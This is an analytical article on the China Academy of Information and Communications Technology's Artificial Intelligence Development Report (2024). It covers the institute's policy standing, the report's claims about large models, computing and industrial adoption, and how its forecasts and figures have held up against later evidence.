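# CAICT's Artificial Intelligence Development Report (2024): its review of large models, its outlook and its view of governance

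## Who publishes the report, and how far does it speak for the Chinese state?

In December 2024 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), published its *Artificial Intelligence Development Report (2024)* (*人工智能发展报告（2024年）*). The 57-page report surveys AI technology, its industrial uses and the governance of its risks, in China and abroad, and ends with an outlook for all three.

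Most of the report concerns large models (大模型), which are neural networks with a very large number of adjustable values, or parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion. Developers train such a network on a large and varied body of text, images or sound and then adapt it to many tasks, whereas older systems each did one job, such as recognising a face. CAICT calls this shift to multi-task systems a new paradigm and says large models have three defining properties: they improve with scale, they handle many tasks, and developers can add specialist knowledge to them, either through further training or by supplying documents while they run.

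General intelligence (通用智能) means AI that can handle most kinds of intellectual task. CAICT says AI is at the "initial stage" of the move towards it, but never defines the term.

### The institute

CAICT, which grew out of telecoms, dates itself to 1957 and describes itself as a think tank for government and a development platform for industry, in an English profile carried by GSA, a mobile industry association. According to the *Knowledge Base* (2018) of DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, CAICT was a key technical certifier in China's trials of 5G mobile networks. DigiChina also reported that CAICT's experts sit on working groups of TC260, the national committee for information security standards, and that its senior staff write articles giving MIIT's view of new technologies. It described the institute as often low-key but with "an outsized influence"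 on the sector.

CAICT also offers services to companies and to governments at every level. Its *产品服务导册* (2021), a guide to its products and services, lists tests of "trustworthy AI", graded assessments of AI systems, standards work, policy research and industrial planning. So when CAICT advises companies in the 2024 report to adopt systematic risk management, it is recommending a kind of work that it does itself. The advice may be right, but CAICT's interest in it is a reason to look for outside evidence.

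CAICT does much of its AI work through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), which CAICT says it set up. It used the alliance to start a safety governance committee and publish a framework for managing AI risk in December 2023, and to launch safety tests of large models in April 2024. An alliance lets a ministry's institute draw companies into tests and shared practices without waiting for a law.

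### The document

The 2024 report is number 202409 in a general series on the digital economy. CAICT's *Collection of 2023 white papers* shows the series' range, with papers on 5G, broadband, global digital governance, Web3 and low-carbon industry. CAICT published the series as white papers until 2024. In a notice at the front of the AI report, it renames them blue papers and promises the same editorial approach and standards, but gives no reason for the change. The same notice appears in the previous issue, *电信业发展蓝皮书* (2024), a September survey of the telecoms business that CAICT wrote with the research arms of China's three big carriers.

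The report has five chapters: seven pages on the overall situation, 24 on technology, 12 on applications, ten on safety governance and four on the outlook. Although it comes from an industry ministry's institute, it has twice as many pages on technology as on applications.

The AI report carries only the academy's name and names no individual, so a reader cannot tell which department wrote which chapter, or whether anyone at the ministry read it before publication. CAICT sometimes gives more detail. The title page of its *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* (2023), on large models in government offices, credits two of the academy's internal institutes.

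Some of the report's evidence comes from CAICT, which is the stated source of six of the eight figures. One of those six is based on a collection of about a hundred application cases. The report also draws on AISHPerf, CAICT's benchmark of AI hardware and software, but gives only a general finding from it, without scores.

CAICT takes its figures for the size of the market from foreign firms and universities. The American market researcher IDC forecast that the world AI industry would reach $623.3 billion in 2024, up 21.5% from the year before. Gartner, another research firm, predicted that more than 80% of enterprises would use generative AI interfaces or applications by 2026. Stanford University's AI Index put investment in generative AI at $25.2 billion in 2023, about nine times the figure for 2022.

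CAICT doesn't always check the claims it borrows. In December 2024 it repeated a Gartner forecast, dated June 2021 in the footnote, that 60% of the data for AI development and analysis would be synthetic "by 2024", without asking whether this had come true. Four of the report's 16 footnotes cite The Paper, a Shanghai news site. The report is a competent industry survey, but its sourcing is thin and its numbers are worth checking separately.

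### The policy setting in 2024

CAICT opens the first chapter with two official references, one of which is Xi Jinping's statement that AI is an important driving force of a new round of technological revolution and industrial change, and will deeply affect the world economy and human civilisation. *大模型与大数据协同赋能驱动的区域经济与社会服务高质量发展* (2024), a newsletter from Peking University's urban governance institute (北京大学城市治理研究院), attributes those words to Xi's letter to the 2024 World Intelligence Industry Expo.

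The first half is older than that. According to *人工智能发展的中国之道* (2026), an overview by the state news agency Xinhua, Xi used the "driving force" phrase at a Politburo study session on 31 October 2018, four years before ChatGPT. He called faster AI development a strategic question on which China's chance to seize the new industrial revolution depended. Because the phrase predates the large-model boom, its presence in the report shows loyalty to the party line but is little evidence of what CAICT thinks of large models.

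The other cue, a January 2024 executive meeting of the State Council, China's cabinet, has more content. The meeting discussed using AI for "new industrialisation", the official term for upgrading the country's industrial base. According to CAICT's summary, the meeting made the deep integration of AI with manufacturing the main focus, and called for faster upgrading of key industries and for more intelligent products.

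Ministries then turned this into tasks. In June 2024 MIIT and three other bodies issued the *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南（2024版）* (2024), a guide to building AI standards. Its stated purposes include supporting new industrialisation and "AI Plus" (人工智能+), the policy of spreading AI through every sector of the economy. MIIT's *关于组织开展人工智能赋能新型工业化典型应用案例征集工作的通知* (2024) asked provinces and state companies for exemplary uses of AI in ten manufacturing industries, including steel and cars. In the same month as the CAICT report, the ministry set up a technical committee to write industry standards for AI, the first of its kind under MIIT, according to Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2024).

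### How much official weight the report has

The report has no legal force. It is not a plan and sets no targets, and in the preface CAICT says it aims to share its findings with the industry. The report carries weight because CAICT does drafting and testing work for the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

The Cybersecurity Law is the best-documented case of CAICT's work reaching official policy, because the account comes from outside the institute. According to DigiChina, CAICT experts contributed to the law, which introduced security reviews of network products, and CAICT then became one of the main organisations certified to take part in those reviews.

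CAICT describes a wider role in the "industrial internet", the networking of factory equipment. It says it led support for drafting a State Council guideline on the subject and the action plans for 2018–2020 and 2021–2023. It also says it designed a standards system, built an industry alliance that had 1,890 members by 2021, and runs five cities' national nodes of an identification system for industrial products.

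On AI, the same guide says only that CAICT supported the State Council's AI development plan and MIIT's three-year action plan, and that it founded AIIA. Across all fields, the guide counts 17 national and 112 ministry documents since 2013 for which CAICT led the drafting support. These are a service provider's claims about itself, and "support" (支撑) could mean anything from a background memo to a full draft. Still, an institute under MIIT would be taking a risk if it invented State Council commissions in a public brochure.

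CAICT's influence has limits, though. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), an American think tank, treated CAICT as the source of one of several approaches to AI governance. A different body, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the binding rules on recommendation algorithms. It also produced a three-year road map for governing all internet algorithms, which nine regulators, including MIIT, signed. Think tanks and ministries are not the only sources of ideas. In *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, also for Carnegie, Sheehan (2024) traces the rules back to face-swap apps, investigative journalism and the "thought leadership" of companies.

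DigiChina read CAICT's white papers partly as an attempt by MIIT to claim a role while rival centres of influence were setting standards and strategy. If that still held in 2024, the AI report reflects both what the ministry's experts believed and how important the ministry wanted others to think it was. The report is close to an official view on standards, testing and industrial policy, but on content control, and especially on the Party leadership's long-term aims, it is evidence from one well-placed participant.

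### General intelligence or economic diffusion?

Analysts outside China disagree about those long-term aims. Some hold that Chinese state bodies are trying to build general intelligence. Others think the state bodies mainly want to spread useful AI through the economy, and that general intelligence is a distant prospect or a fashionable phrase. Which view is right matters a good deal for judging whether China and the United States are in the same race.

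The case for diffusion rests on official instructions, which in 2024 were about manufacturing, standards and model cases. Xinhua traces a series of state plans from 2016 to the 2025 recommendations for the next five-year plan, which call for AI Plus to be carried out in full. Other state-linked researchers explain diffusion in theoretical terms. 中国新一代人工智能发展战略研究院's *中国新一代人工智能科技产业发展报告（2024）* (2024), a policy institute's study of 4,311 Chinese AI companies, calls AI a general-purpose technology and describes its spread outwards from a few centres as the basic way it drives the economy.

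CAICT's next survey, *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (January 2026), moved in the same direction. CAICT added the word "industry" to the title, and the preface describes AI as moving from being capable to being useful.

Yet that same preface contains some of the best evidence that CAICT sees AI as more than better factory software. CAICT writes that the road to general AI may pass through several uncertain "singularities" (奇点). In the body of the report, it describes models that learn from their own experience and systems that improve themselves, and it treats both as real advances. These passages are hard to dismiss as leftover hype from 2023.

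Part of the disagreement is about translation. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean "artificial general intelligence", which suggests a humanlike mind, or "general-purpose AI". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University chose "general purpose" when it translated CAICT's 2023 report on government use. According to the translator's note, Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable form of AI. It also refers readers to William Hannas and colleagues' 2022 CSET study of China's paths to "general" AI.

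The passage that prompted the note supports the translator's reading. In it, CAICT wrote that large models such as ChatGPT had set off a boom in 通用人工智能. In 2023 that could hardly have meant a boom in machines with human-level minds. If CAICT used the word in the same sense a year later, then "moving towards general intelligence" means building models that do more jobs. That is consistent with diffusion, because a model that can do many jobs is cheaper to spread through an economy than a separate system for each.

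The translation point doesn't settle everything, because a road with uncertain singularities along it leads somewhere nobody has yet reached. By January 2026, then, the looser sense no longer fits comfortably. CAICT probably holds both ideas at once, with diffusion as its current work and something more ambitious as a later goal, and has never had to say how far apart they are.

CAICT is an institute of China's industry ministry, so it would write about industry whatever the leadership hopes for in the long run. Its emphasis on application is therefore weaker evidence of national intent than it seems. Its remarks on general AI are perhaps slightly stronger evidence, because its remit did not require them.

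## What does the report say about large models and computing, and what did it expect next?

In the technology chapter, CAICT describes the large models of late 2024, the chips and data behind them, and the problems their developers hadn't solved. It credits the progress of language models since 2023 to four changes: longer context, denser knowledge, a "mixture-of-experts" design, and reasoning trained by reinforcement learning. The list is sensible, although one item relies on a figure that doesn't make sense.

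### Four gains in language models

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By CAICT's figures, the context window of Google's Gemini grew from 32,000 tokens in version 1.0 to a million in version 1.5, and that of Alibaba's Qwen grew from 8,000 to 128,000 over three versions. CAICT says the leading models could all handle at least 128,000 tokens, which it equates with several hundred thousand words or characters. That estimate is high for English, in which 128,000 tokens are roughly 100,000 words.

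A mixture-of-experts model consists of many sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so the model can grow without using more computation per token. CAICT says this design lets a model hold more knowledge, and later evidence supports this. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions, ranging from familiar to very obscure. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while the number used per token explained only 41%.

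The newest change was the use of reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. OpenAI's o1 models, released in September 2024, write out intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI improved these steps through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. It did this in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of data. CAICT noted the models' strong results in science and mathematics and their ability to catch and correct mistakes.

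### The knowledge-density figure

CAICT says the "knowledge density" of large models doubles every eight months on average. Its example compares GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters in June 2020, with MiniCPM-2.4B, which the Chinese company ModelBest (面壁智能) released in February 2024. CAICT says the smaller model performs equally well with 2.4 billion parameters, and it puts the increase in density at about 86-fold.

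But 175 divided by 2.4 is 73, and growing by that factor in the 44 months between the two releases would require doubling about every seven months. Doubling every eight months gives a factor of only 45.

CAICT cites no source for the claim, but it very probably comes from ModelBest, the company that made the small model. ModelBest's slide deck *端侧通用人工智能大模型发展趋势及技术解析* (2024) gives the same eight-month doubling in nearly the same words. The slides give "2B" parameters as the size needed to match GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The ratio is 87.5, close to CAICT's 86. CAICT seems to have taken a company's rounded promotional figure and printed it as a fact about the whole industry.

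Researchers at Tsinghua University and ModelBest soon produced a more careful measure. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, trained a family of small reference models and worked out how test scores rise with size. For any other model, they then calculated how large a reference model would have to be to get the same score. Density is that "effective" size divided by the real one:

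density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A 2.4-billion-parameter model that scores the same as a 7-billion-parameter reference model has a density of about 2.9. Across 29 open models and five benchmarks, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. The team later extended the work to 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and found a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

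These estimates don't simply correct CAICT's figure. Xiao and colleagues fitted their trend to models released since 2023 and found that growth had sped up after ChatGPT. Doubling every 3.5 months over the whole period from GPT-3 to MiniCPM would mean a gain of about 6,000-fold, which nobody claims. The team also says the rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models.

A bigger problem is that CAICT explains density as storing more knowledge, while benchmarks of mathematics, coding and logic mostly measure skill. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that models store about two bits of knowledge per parameter when they have seen each fact often enough. At that rate, MiniCPM could hold about 5 billion bits and GPT-3 up to 350 billion. Li compared 100 open models by release date and found no significant improvement over time in factual recall at a given size. According to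 a re-examination on the forum LessWrong, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Li overstated how precisely recall tracks size but was right about the general result.

Small models became much more capable for their size, as CAICT says, but there is little sign that they became better at storing facts. That difference is important for a company choosing a model to answer questions about its own products.

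### How the three limits have held up

CAICT said that o1 still generalised poorly to open-ended and more complex problems, that developers could not eliminate hallucination (confident but false output), and that training cost too much.

The report's judgement on reasoning has held up least well. In January 2026 CAICT still listed weak complex reasoning as a common fault, but by April Li was calling the saturation of reasoning benchmarks "widely-reported". Saturation means that many models score too well for the tests to separate them. CAICT had suggested fine-tuning on specialist data and adding knowledge graphs, which are structured databases of facts. In its 2025 report, CAICT attributes much of the improvement on complex tasks to reinforcement learning.

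Hallucination has decreased, but it has been harder to fix. Li describes asking successive models about a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024 GPT-4o knew that the contest existed but invented the names of its challenges. By April 2026 three leading models could list real challenges from several years. But even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably recall much rarer facts, such as the field and one genuine work of a researcher with 10 to 50 citations. Reasoning can't produce a fact of that kind if the model hasn't stored it. One of CAICT's remedies, having the model look up documents before it answers, suits this problem well.

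CAICT was half right about cost. The price of using a model at a given level of capability has fallen sharply. Tsinghua University puts the price of GPT-3.5-level output at $20 per million tokens in late 2022 and 7.5 cents, about 1/266th as much, by August 2024. But staying at the frontier has become more expensive. The 2025 report cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the 11 largest cloud companies would spend $445 billion on capital investment in 2025, 56% more than in 2024.

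### A scaling law with diminishing returns

In the preface, CAICT says the scaling law "still holds". This is compatible with its statement in the outlook that pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, brings diminishing returns.

The scaling law is a measured relation between a model's loss, or prediction error, and the computing power, parameters and data that go into it. In simple form, loss is proportional to computing power raised to a small negative exponent. If that exponent were −0.05, for illustration, each tenfold increase in computing power would multiply the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, cutting it by about 11%. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67, then 2.38, then 2.12. Even with the law holding exactly, the gains shrink from 0.33 to 0.29 to 0.26, while each step takes ten times as much computing power as the last. Halving the loss would take about a million times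 the computing power.

A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to decide where more chips would help most. CAICT expected this to be in post-training and inference (running finished models). Its worry that scaling might reach a ceiling was common in China. Li Guojie (2025), a senior computer scientist, listed this possible ceiling among the questions of general concern in *智能计算技术的历史性突破与巨大挑战*, a review written the same month.

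A year later CAICT went further and wrote that scaling was unlikely to bring a qualitative change in the short term. It pointed to three Chinese models, Kimi K2, Qwen3-Max-Preview and Ling-1T, which had reached a trillion parameters without a leap like o1's. That is weak evidence, because parameters are only one part of scaling. By CAICT's figures, Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 tokens per parameter, against 554 for the much smaller Qwen2.5-32B. These models can't show what happens when computing, data and parameters all grow together. Li found that scores on factual knowledge, at least, kept rising steadily with the logarithm of model size.

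### Chips, software and data

CAICT calls the large model an "experimental scientific apparatus" that needs repeated trials and very reliable equipment. Its example is Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. CAICT says that training it on 15.6 trillion tokens took 54 days on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with 466 interruptions. The 54 days look too short and are probably the period over which Meta counted interruptions. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ in all. To finish in 54 days, the chips would have had to average about half their theoretical peak speed, including stoppages, which would be exceptionally good for a cluster of that size.

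CAICT saw memory and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks. Before a processor can produce the next token, it has to fetch the model's parameters and the stored results of earlier calculations, and faster arithmetic doesn't help while it waits for that data. CAICT's evidence was weak. It cited Nvidia's B200, which had 2.4 times the memory capacity and bandwidth of the H100 and 2.2 times the computing power, but those increases are similar. The diagnosis still held up. CAICT's 2025 report describes "supernodes" as the core unit for future large-scale training. These join hundreds or thousands of processors through very fast links so that they work as one machine.

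Nvidia dominated the AI chip market, and CAICT named three kinds of challenger: established chip companies such as AMD and Intel, start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq, and internet companies designing their own chips (Google, Microsoft and Meta). None of these is Chinese. CAICT mentioned Huawei's AI processor only to say that a Tencent software tool supports it, and the only Chinese chip it praised was an experimental optical one from Tsinghua. It did not mention the US export controls that restricted China's access to advanced chips.

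CAICT was much more forthcoming about Chinese software. It says PyTorch, the framework that Meta originally developed, had come to dominate academic work, with its share of papers rising from 51% to 60% between 2020 and 2023. It reports 10.7 million developers for Baidu's PaddlePaddle and 7.8 million users for Huawei's MindSpore, and predicts new opportunities for both in industry.

CAICT almost certainly knew about the hardware problem, since Li Guojie was openly discussing the shortage of computing power that same month. A state institute may have found the subject awkward while there was little success to report. By January 2026 CAICT had successes to report. It wrote that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had shown that the country's models could lead innovation with limited resources. It named Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and Alibaba's Panjiu 128 as supernodes, and said that the United States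 was using export controls to protect its lead. It also reported that some Chinese chips ran DeepSeek-R1 about as accurately as foreign systems. Accuracy shows only that a chip gives the right output, not how fast it runs, what it costs or whether it can train such a model.

CAICT repeated a prediction that language models would use up the available text on the internet by 2026, and hoped that synthetic data, which computers generate, would fill the gap. Its main example was Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B. Nvidia used only about 20,000 human-labelled examples to train the base model to follow instructions, and generated more than 98% of the data for that stage. This example doesn't show that synthetic data can fill the gap, because the predicted shortage concerns pre-training, which uses vastly more text.

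CAICT seems to misdescribe another borrowed figure in the same chapter. It says that CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for errors in computer code, reached an "accuracy" of 63%. It adds in the same sentence that people preferred the model's reviews to human ones, so 63% is probably the share of comparisons in which people preferred the model's review.

### How the technical forecasts turned out

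CAICT expected four developments in the near term: more computing for post-training and inference, natively multimodal models, more capable agents, and embodied AI. It gave no dates or quantities, so most of these forecasts would have been hard to get wrong.

The shift towards inference is clear in usage but not yet proven in computing power. China's inference data exceeded its training data for the first time in 2026, according to a report from another research institute, covered by China.com.cn (2026) in *最新报告显示我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量*. By June China was processing more than 175 trillion tokens a day, over a thousand times the level of early 2024. Tokens are only a rough guide to computing, since a large model uses far more computing per token than a small one.

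CAICT was more specific about how reasoning would improve, but its forecast was wrong. It twice named self-play reinforcement learning as a promising new paradigm. In self-play, a system improves by competing against versions of itself, as Go programs do. In January 2025, weeks after the report came out, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained with a simpler method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

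GRPO has the model write several answers to the same question. A program marks each answer, for example 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. It then compares each mark with the group's average:

advantage = (mark − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If two out of eight answers are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so developers need problems of suitable difficulty.

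CAICT was right about reinforcement learning but wrong about the form it would take. DeepSeek had already published GRPO in early 2024, but the 2024 report doesn't mention the company. By January 2026, CAICT was calling GRPO the most widely used reinforcement learning method for large models. The answers a model generates in GRPO arguably compete with each other, but no opponent gets stronger, and the questions and marking come from outside. CAICT's own tests also showed leading Chinese models level with foreign ones on basic abilities but clearly behind on reasoning.

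Natively multimodal models handle text, images and sound in one network, whereas earlier systems attached separate image models to a language model. This forecast came true, but the change was already under way, as CAICT itself counted GPT-4o and Gemini as end-to-end designs. Its 2025 report said the approach was maturing and cited models that both understand and generate images. Agents, which plan steps and use tools to carry out a task, also advanced, and CAICT said agent abilities were becoming a standard feature of new models.

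Embodied AI, which acts through a body such as a robot or vehicle, has progressed more slowly. CAICT counted 30 completed training grounds for robots in China by the end of 2025. It also reported that repeated training in a car factory had made one company's humanoid robots about 25% more efficient at moving goods. But humanoids still worked mostly in teaching, performances and reception. Developers thought they needed at least a million hours of real behavioural data, perhaps ten million, and had far less. Robots could also fail badly at tasks outside their training data.

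In January 2026 CAICT placed embodied AI between laboratory tests and large-scale commercial use. In October its AI institute and partners still described a critical period in that transition, which they now called a move from "performance" to "application", according to Yicai's *中国信通院人工智能所联合发布《具身智能发展报告（2026年）》* (2026). The notice also promised "cool thinking" about the industry's boom. CAICT's description of embodied AI as a step forward still looks reasonable, but the move to large-scale commercial use is taking time.

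For the longer term, CAICT looked to analogue and quantum chips and to brain-inspired computing built on them. Two years is too short a time to judge that outlook, but in its 2025 report's outlook CAICT drops brain-inspired computing and turns to "world models", which let an AI system predict how the physical world will respond to its actions.

### What CAICT says about general intelligence

The 2024 report places AI at the "initial stage" and otherwise makes only scattered remarks on general intelligence. CAICT calls the combination of large models, computing power and data one of the main possible routes to it. It expects language models to become the hub of a future general system, and treats multimodal models and embodied AI as important parts of the path. It gives no date for general intelligence and no test for whether it has been reached. It also doesn't consider the possibility that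 AI takes over AI research and speeds up its own development. The closest it comes is to hope that AI will help clean training data and that agents will optimise themselves.

The 2025 report is more concrete about self-improvement. CAICT says models are moving from an era of human data to an "era of experience". As examples of autonomous evolution, it cites AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, two systems that improve programs through repeated trial and selection.

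But CAICT doesn't say what would happen at one of its uncertain "singularities", or whether self-improvement would be the cause. In its own benchmark results, autonomous learning was among the abilities in which large models were weak and slow to improve.

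## Where does the report find AI in use, and how did it expect industry to change?

CAICT says that large models had spread through industry "fast at both ends, slow in the middle" (两端快、中间慢). The ends are research and design on one side, and marketing, customer service and management on the other. The middle is production, where large models had made much less progress by late 2024.

CAICT says that factories were already making wide use of small models, which do narrow jobs such as recognising images or speech, because they are accurate and cheap to run. It expects companies to combine them with large models and sees no reason for large models to replace them. The Tencent Research Institute's *工业大模型应用报告* (2024) had already forecast in March 2024 that the two would coexist in industry for a long time, with large models in a U-shaped distribution and small ones in an inverted U.

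### Why production lags

CAICT considers research well suited to large models because it rests on solid theory and usually has good datasets. Customer service and marketing are similar across industries, so most companies try large models there first.

Large models are harder to use in production, partly because they write answers token by token, while a controller on a moving line may have only a fraction of a second to respond. Engineers also need the same conditions to produce the same decision, and they need to know the reason for it. Mistakes can do more damage than they would in an advertisement, since a wrong furnace setting can ruin a batch. CAICT concludes that factories cannot yet let a model's "weakly explainable" output direct work on the line.

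Data is also scarce. A production line that makes one faulty part in 10,000 yields only 100 faulty examples per million parts. Later evidence supports CAICT's view. By January 2026 CAICT had assessed datasets at several large state-owned companies and found repeated content, narrow sources and material unrelated to the work. It called data quality the bottleneck for specialised industry models.

Companies' use of AI also varied by industry. Equipment makers used it in both design and manufacturing, and consumer-goods companies used it for new products and marketing. Producers of raw materials used it mainly to control production. The steelmaker Baosteel, for example, used AI to monitor its blast furnaces in real time, though CAICT doesn't say that the system used a large model.

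### Three cases

In research, CAICT describes a model for drug molecules that reduces the number of compounds people have to screen. The report says the model shortened the search for a lead compound, the starting point for a new drug, from several years to several months and cut the cost of that research by about 70%. The saving is large, but it applies to an early stage, and a lead compound still has to go through further development and clinical trials.

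The report's service example is a "digital human" medical assistant that answers patients' questions around the clock and helps direct them to the right department. CAICT says it greatly improves efficiency but gives no figure.

As an example of AI in production, CAICT cites the electronics company TCL, which used computer vision to find defects in liquid-crystal panels. CAICT reports accuracy above 90% and a production cycle 60% shorter. The accuracy figure means little without knowing how many faulty panels the system misses and how many good ones it rejects. If 2% of panels were faulty, a system that passed every panel would be 98% accurate and find no faults.

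CAICT does not name the drug model or the medical assistant, and it does not explain who measured the gains, or how, in any of the three cases. It also does not say that TCL's system was a large model. Inspecting images is a typical job for small models, so the case is better evidence that AI is used in production than that large models are.

### A hundred excellent cases

CAICT's statistical evidence is a chart that places about a hundred "excellent cases" (优秀案例) along the production chain. In its 2025 report, CAICT says production's share rose from 18.8% to 25.9% and describes a "breakthrough in the middle".

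A rise of 7.1 percentage points sounds substantial, but it could easily be chance. Suppose that each year's chart covers 100 cases. The number for the second year is an assumption, since CAICT doesn't state it. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary between random samples, is then:

√(0.188 × 0.812 ÷ 100 + 0.259 × 0.741 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.059, or 5.9 points

The rise is only 1.2 standard errors. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 23% of the time. CAICT would need roughly 260 cases a year for a rise of this size to reach the usual threshold of about two standard errors.

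Even that calculation is generous, because it treats the cases as a random sample when they were chosen for being excellent. If officials ask for more examples from manufacturing, as MIIT did in 2024, production's share can rise without any change in what ordinary factories do. The two charts may also count different things, because CAICT labels the first as AI applications and the second as large models in industry.

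The reported changes are also hard to reconcile. CAICT says the share for research and design fell slightly and the share for operations, already the highest, rose slightly. If production gained 7.1 points, some other category must have lost at least several points, but CAICT doesn't mention one.

The general pattern is still believable, because the reasons for it are good and Tencent's researchers had described the same pattern. The size of the change is much less certain.

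### Advice to companies

CAICT sets out six steps for adopting large models, and the first is to analyze what the company needs. AISpeech, a Chinese speech-technology company, studied passenger services and maintenance on Suzhou's metro and then helped build a voice platform for several lines.

The company then chooses between open and closed models, between a public cloud and its own machines, and between large and small models. CAICT suggests a model such as Qwen-72B for demanding work and one such as Qwen-7B for simpler tasks or to run on a device.

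A model's size largely determines how many chips a company needs to run it. CAICT tells companies to consider the number of simultaneous users, the memory on each chip and quantisation, which means storing each parameter in fewer bits. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter model takes up 144 gigabytes, too much for one 80-gigabyte chip. At four bits it takes up 36 gigabytes and fits on one, usually with some loss of quality. A 7-billion-parameter model needs only 14 gigabytes even at 16 bits. Each user's session requires additional memory.

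The third step is a shared platform for data, models and computing, so that departments don't each build their own. The bank ICBC uses one to combine large and small models in customer service and risk control. Agents come next, and CAICT presents them as a remedy for models that have "a brain but no hands", because agents can use small models, databases or other software. CAICT says GPT-3.5 solved 48% of the problems in the programming test HumanEval and GPT-4 solved 67%. It adds that GPT-3.5 with an agent workflow could overtake GPT-4, but gives no score for that combination.

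The remaining steps are an operations system, for monitoring and updating models in use, and risk management.

This advice is sensible but rather general. CAICT based it on projects that it presents as successes, so a company can't learn from it why other projects failed or what any project cost. In January 2026 CAICT still described adoption as difficult and shallow. By then it was adapting its advice to the type of company. Large state-owned firms usually planned from the top, while small ones began with a light trial.

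### The size of the market

CAICT cites IDC's forecast of a $623.3 billion world AI market in 2024 without giving the forecast's title or date. It also reports that AI investment worldwide reached $31.6 billion in the first half of 2024, up 84% on a year earlier, but gives no source. Six of the ten largest deals went to large-model companies and totalled $13.5 billion, about 43% of the investment if both figures cover the same deals.

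Chinese AI companies raised much less than American ones in the first half of 2025, $3.67 billion compared with $38.1 billion by CAICT's count. Roughly 4% of the Chinese total, about 1 billion yuan, went to companies applying AI to industry. Manufacturers may still have been investing in AI, since big ones can pay for it from their own budgets.

CAICT also measures the size of China's AI industry. In January 2026 it put the "core" AI industry at over 900 billion yuan for 2024, up 24%, and expected over 1.2 trillion for 2025. In August it confirmed a 2025 total above 1.2 trillion but reported 40% growth, according to 许 (2026), in *中国信通院：2025年中国人工智能产业规模超1.2万亿元 同比增40%*. An increase from 900 billion to 1.2 trillion is only 33%.

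The difference is probably due to rounding, since both totals are given as "over" a round number. Growth of 40% from 900 billion gives 1.26 trillion, which fits "over 1.2 trillion". CAICT may also have changed its definition, because in August it referred to the "AI industry" without the word "core".

CAICT's breakdown by layer supports the 40%. Dividing each layer's 2025 share by its growth gives its relative size in 2024, and from that its contribution to the increase:

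| Layer | Share in 2025 | Growth in 2025 | Implied share in 2024 | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 38% | 59% | 33% | 49% |
| Models and frameworks | 7% | 189% | 3% | 16% |
| Applications | 55% | 22% | 63% | 35% |

The combined growth comes to 40%. About half of that growth came from the base layer, broadly the chips, computing and data that AI runs on. Applications were still the largest layer but grew most slowly. 许 reported that Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Shandong together made up more than 80% of the industry.

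### The outlook for industry

CAICT expected better industry data to lead to general models for each sector, which companies could adapt cheaply to their own needs. It thought that tuning by industry experts would make models more stable and accurate, and that people would increasingly use them through speech, video and brain-computer interfaces. Most importantly, it expected large models to move from document search, operating guidance and customer service into core work such as optimising production. It gave no dates or quantities for these changes.

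The idea of a move into core work was also already in circulation. *北京市人工智能大模型行业应用分析报告* (2024), a Beijing city government study of large models in industry, had described them in almost the same way, as advancing from marginal uses towards core ones.

Sector models did arrive, and by the 2025 report one open-source community alone offered 78 industry models from state-owned companies. Steadier performance is harder to establish. CAICT describes a steel mill that used a large prediction model to forecast how far hot metal would spread sideways during rolling. The share of forecasts accurate to within two millimetres rose to 83%, so about one in six still missed that margin. This is progress in bringing AI into production, but an engineer would still want to check the forecasts.

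People now commonly use AI through speech and video, but not through brain-computer interfaces. In November 2026, the People's Daily Online article *人工智能等新技术加速链接千行百业* described these interfaces mainly as aids for communication, device control and rehabilitation, and said their practical abilities still needed testing.

Usage data suggest that the ends of the industrial chain were still ahead of the middle in 2025. CAICT estimated that public cloud services in China would process 2,000 trillion tokens that year, compared with IDC's figure of 114 trillion for 2024. More than half of this usage went to text processing, role play, assistants, search, coding and marketing. The figures leave out models that organisations run privately, so they probably understate use in factories.

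### AI Plus and "accelerated diffusion"

In August 2025 the State Council set numerical targets for the spread of AI, which CAICT's outlook had not included. The council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. The targets are for adoption of "new-generation smart terminals and agents" to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

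The policy's targets are consistent with the direction of CAICT's forecast but are little help in judging its accuracy. The sentence that sets them doesn't specify whether the percentage refers to people, households or companies, or how often they must use the technology. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts, China could reach 90% with little change in its factories.

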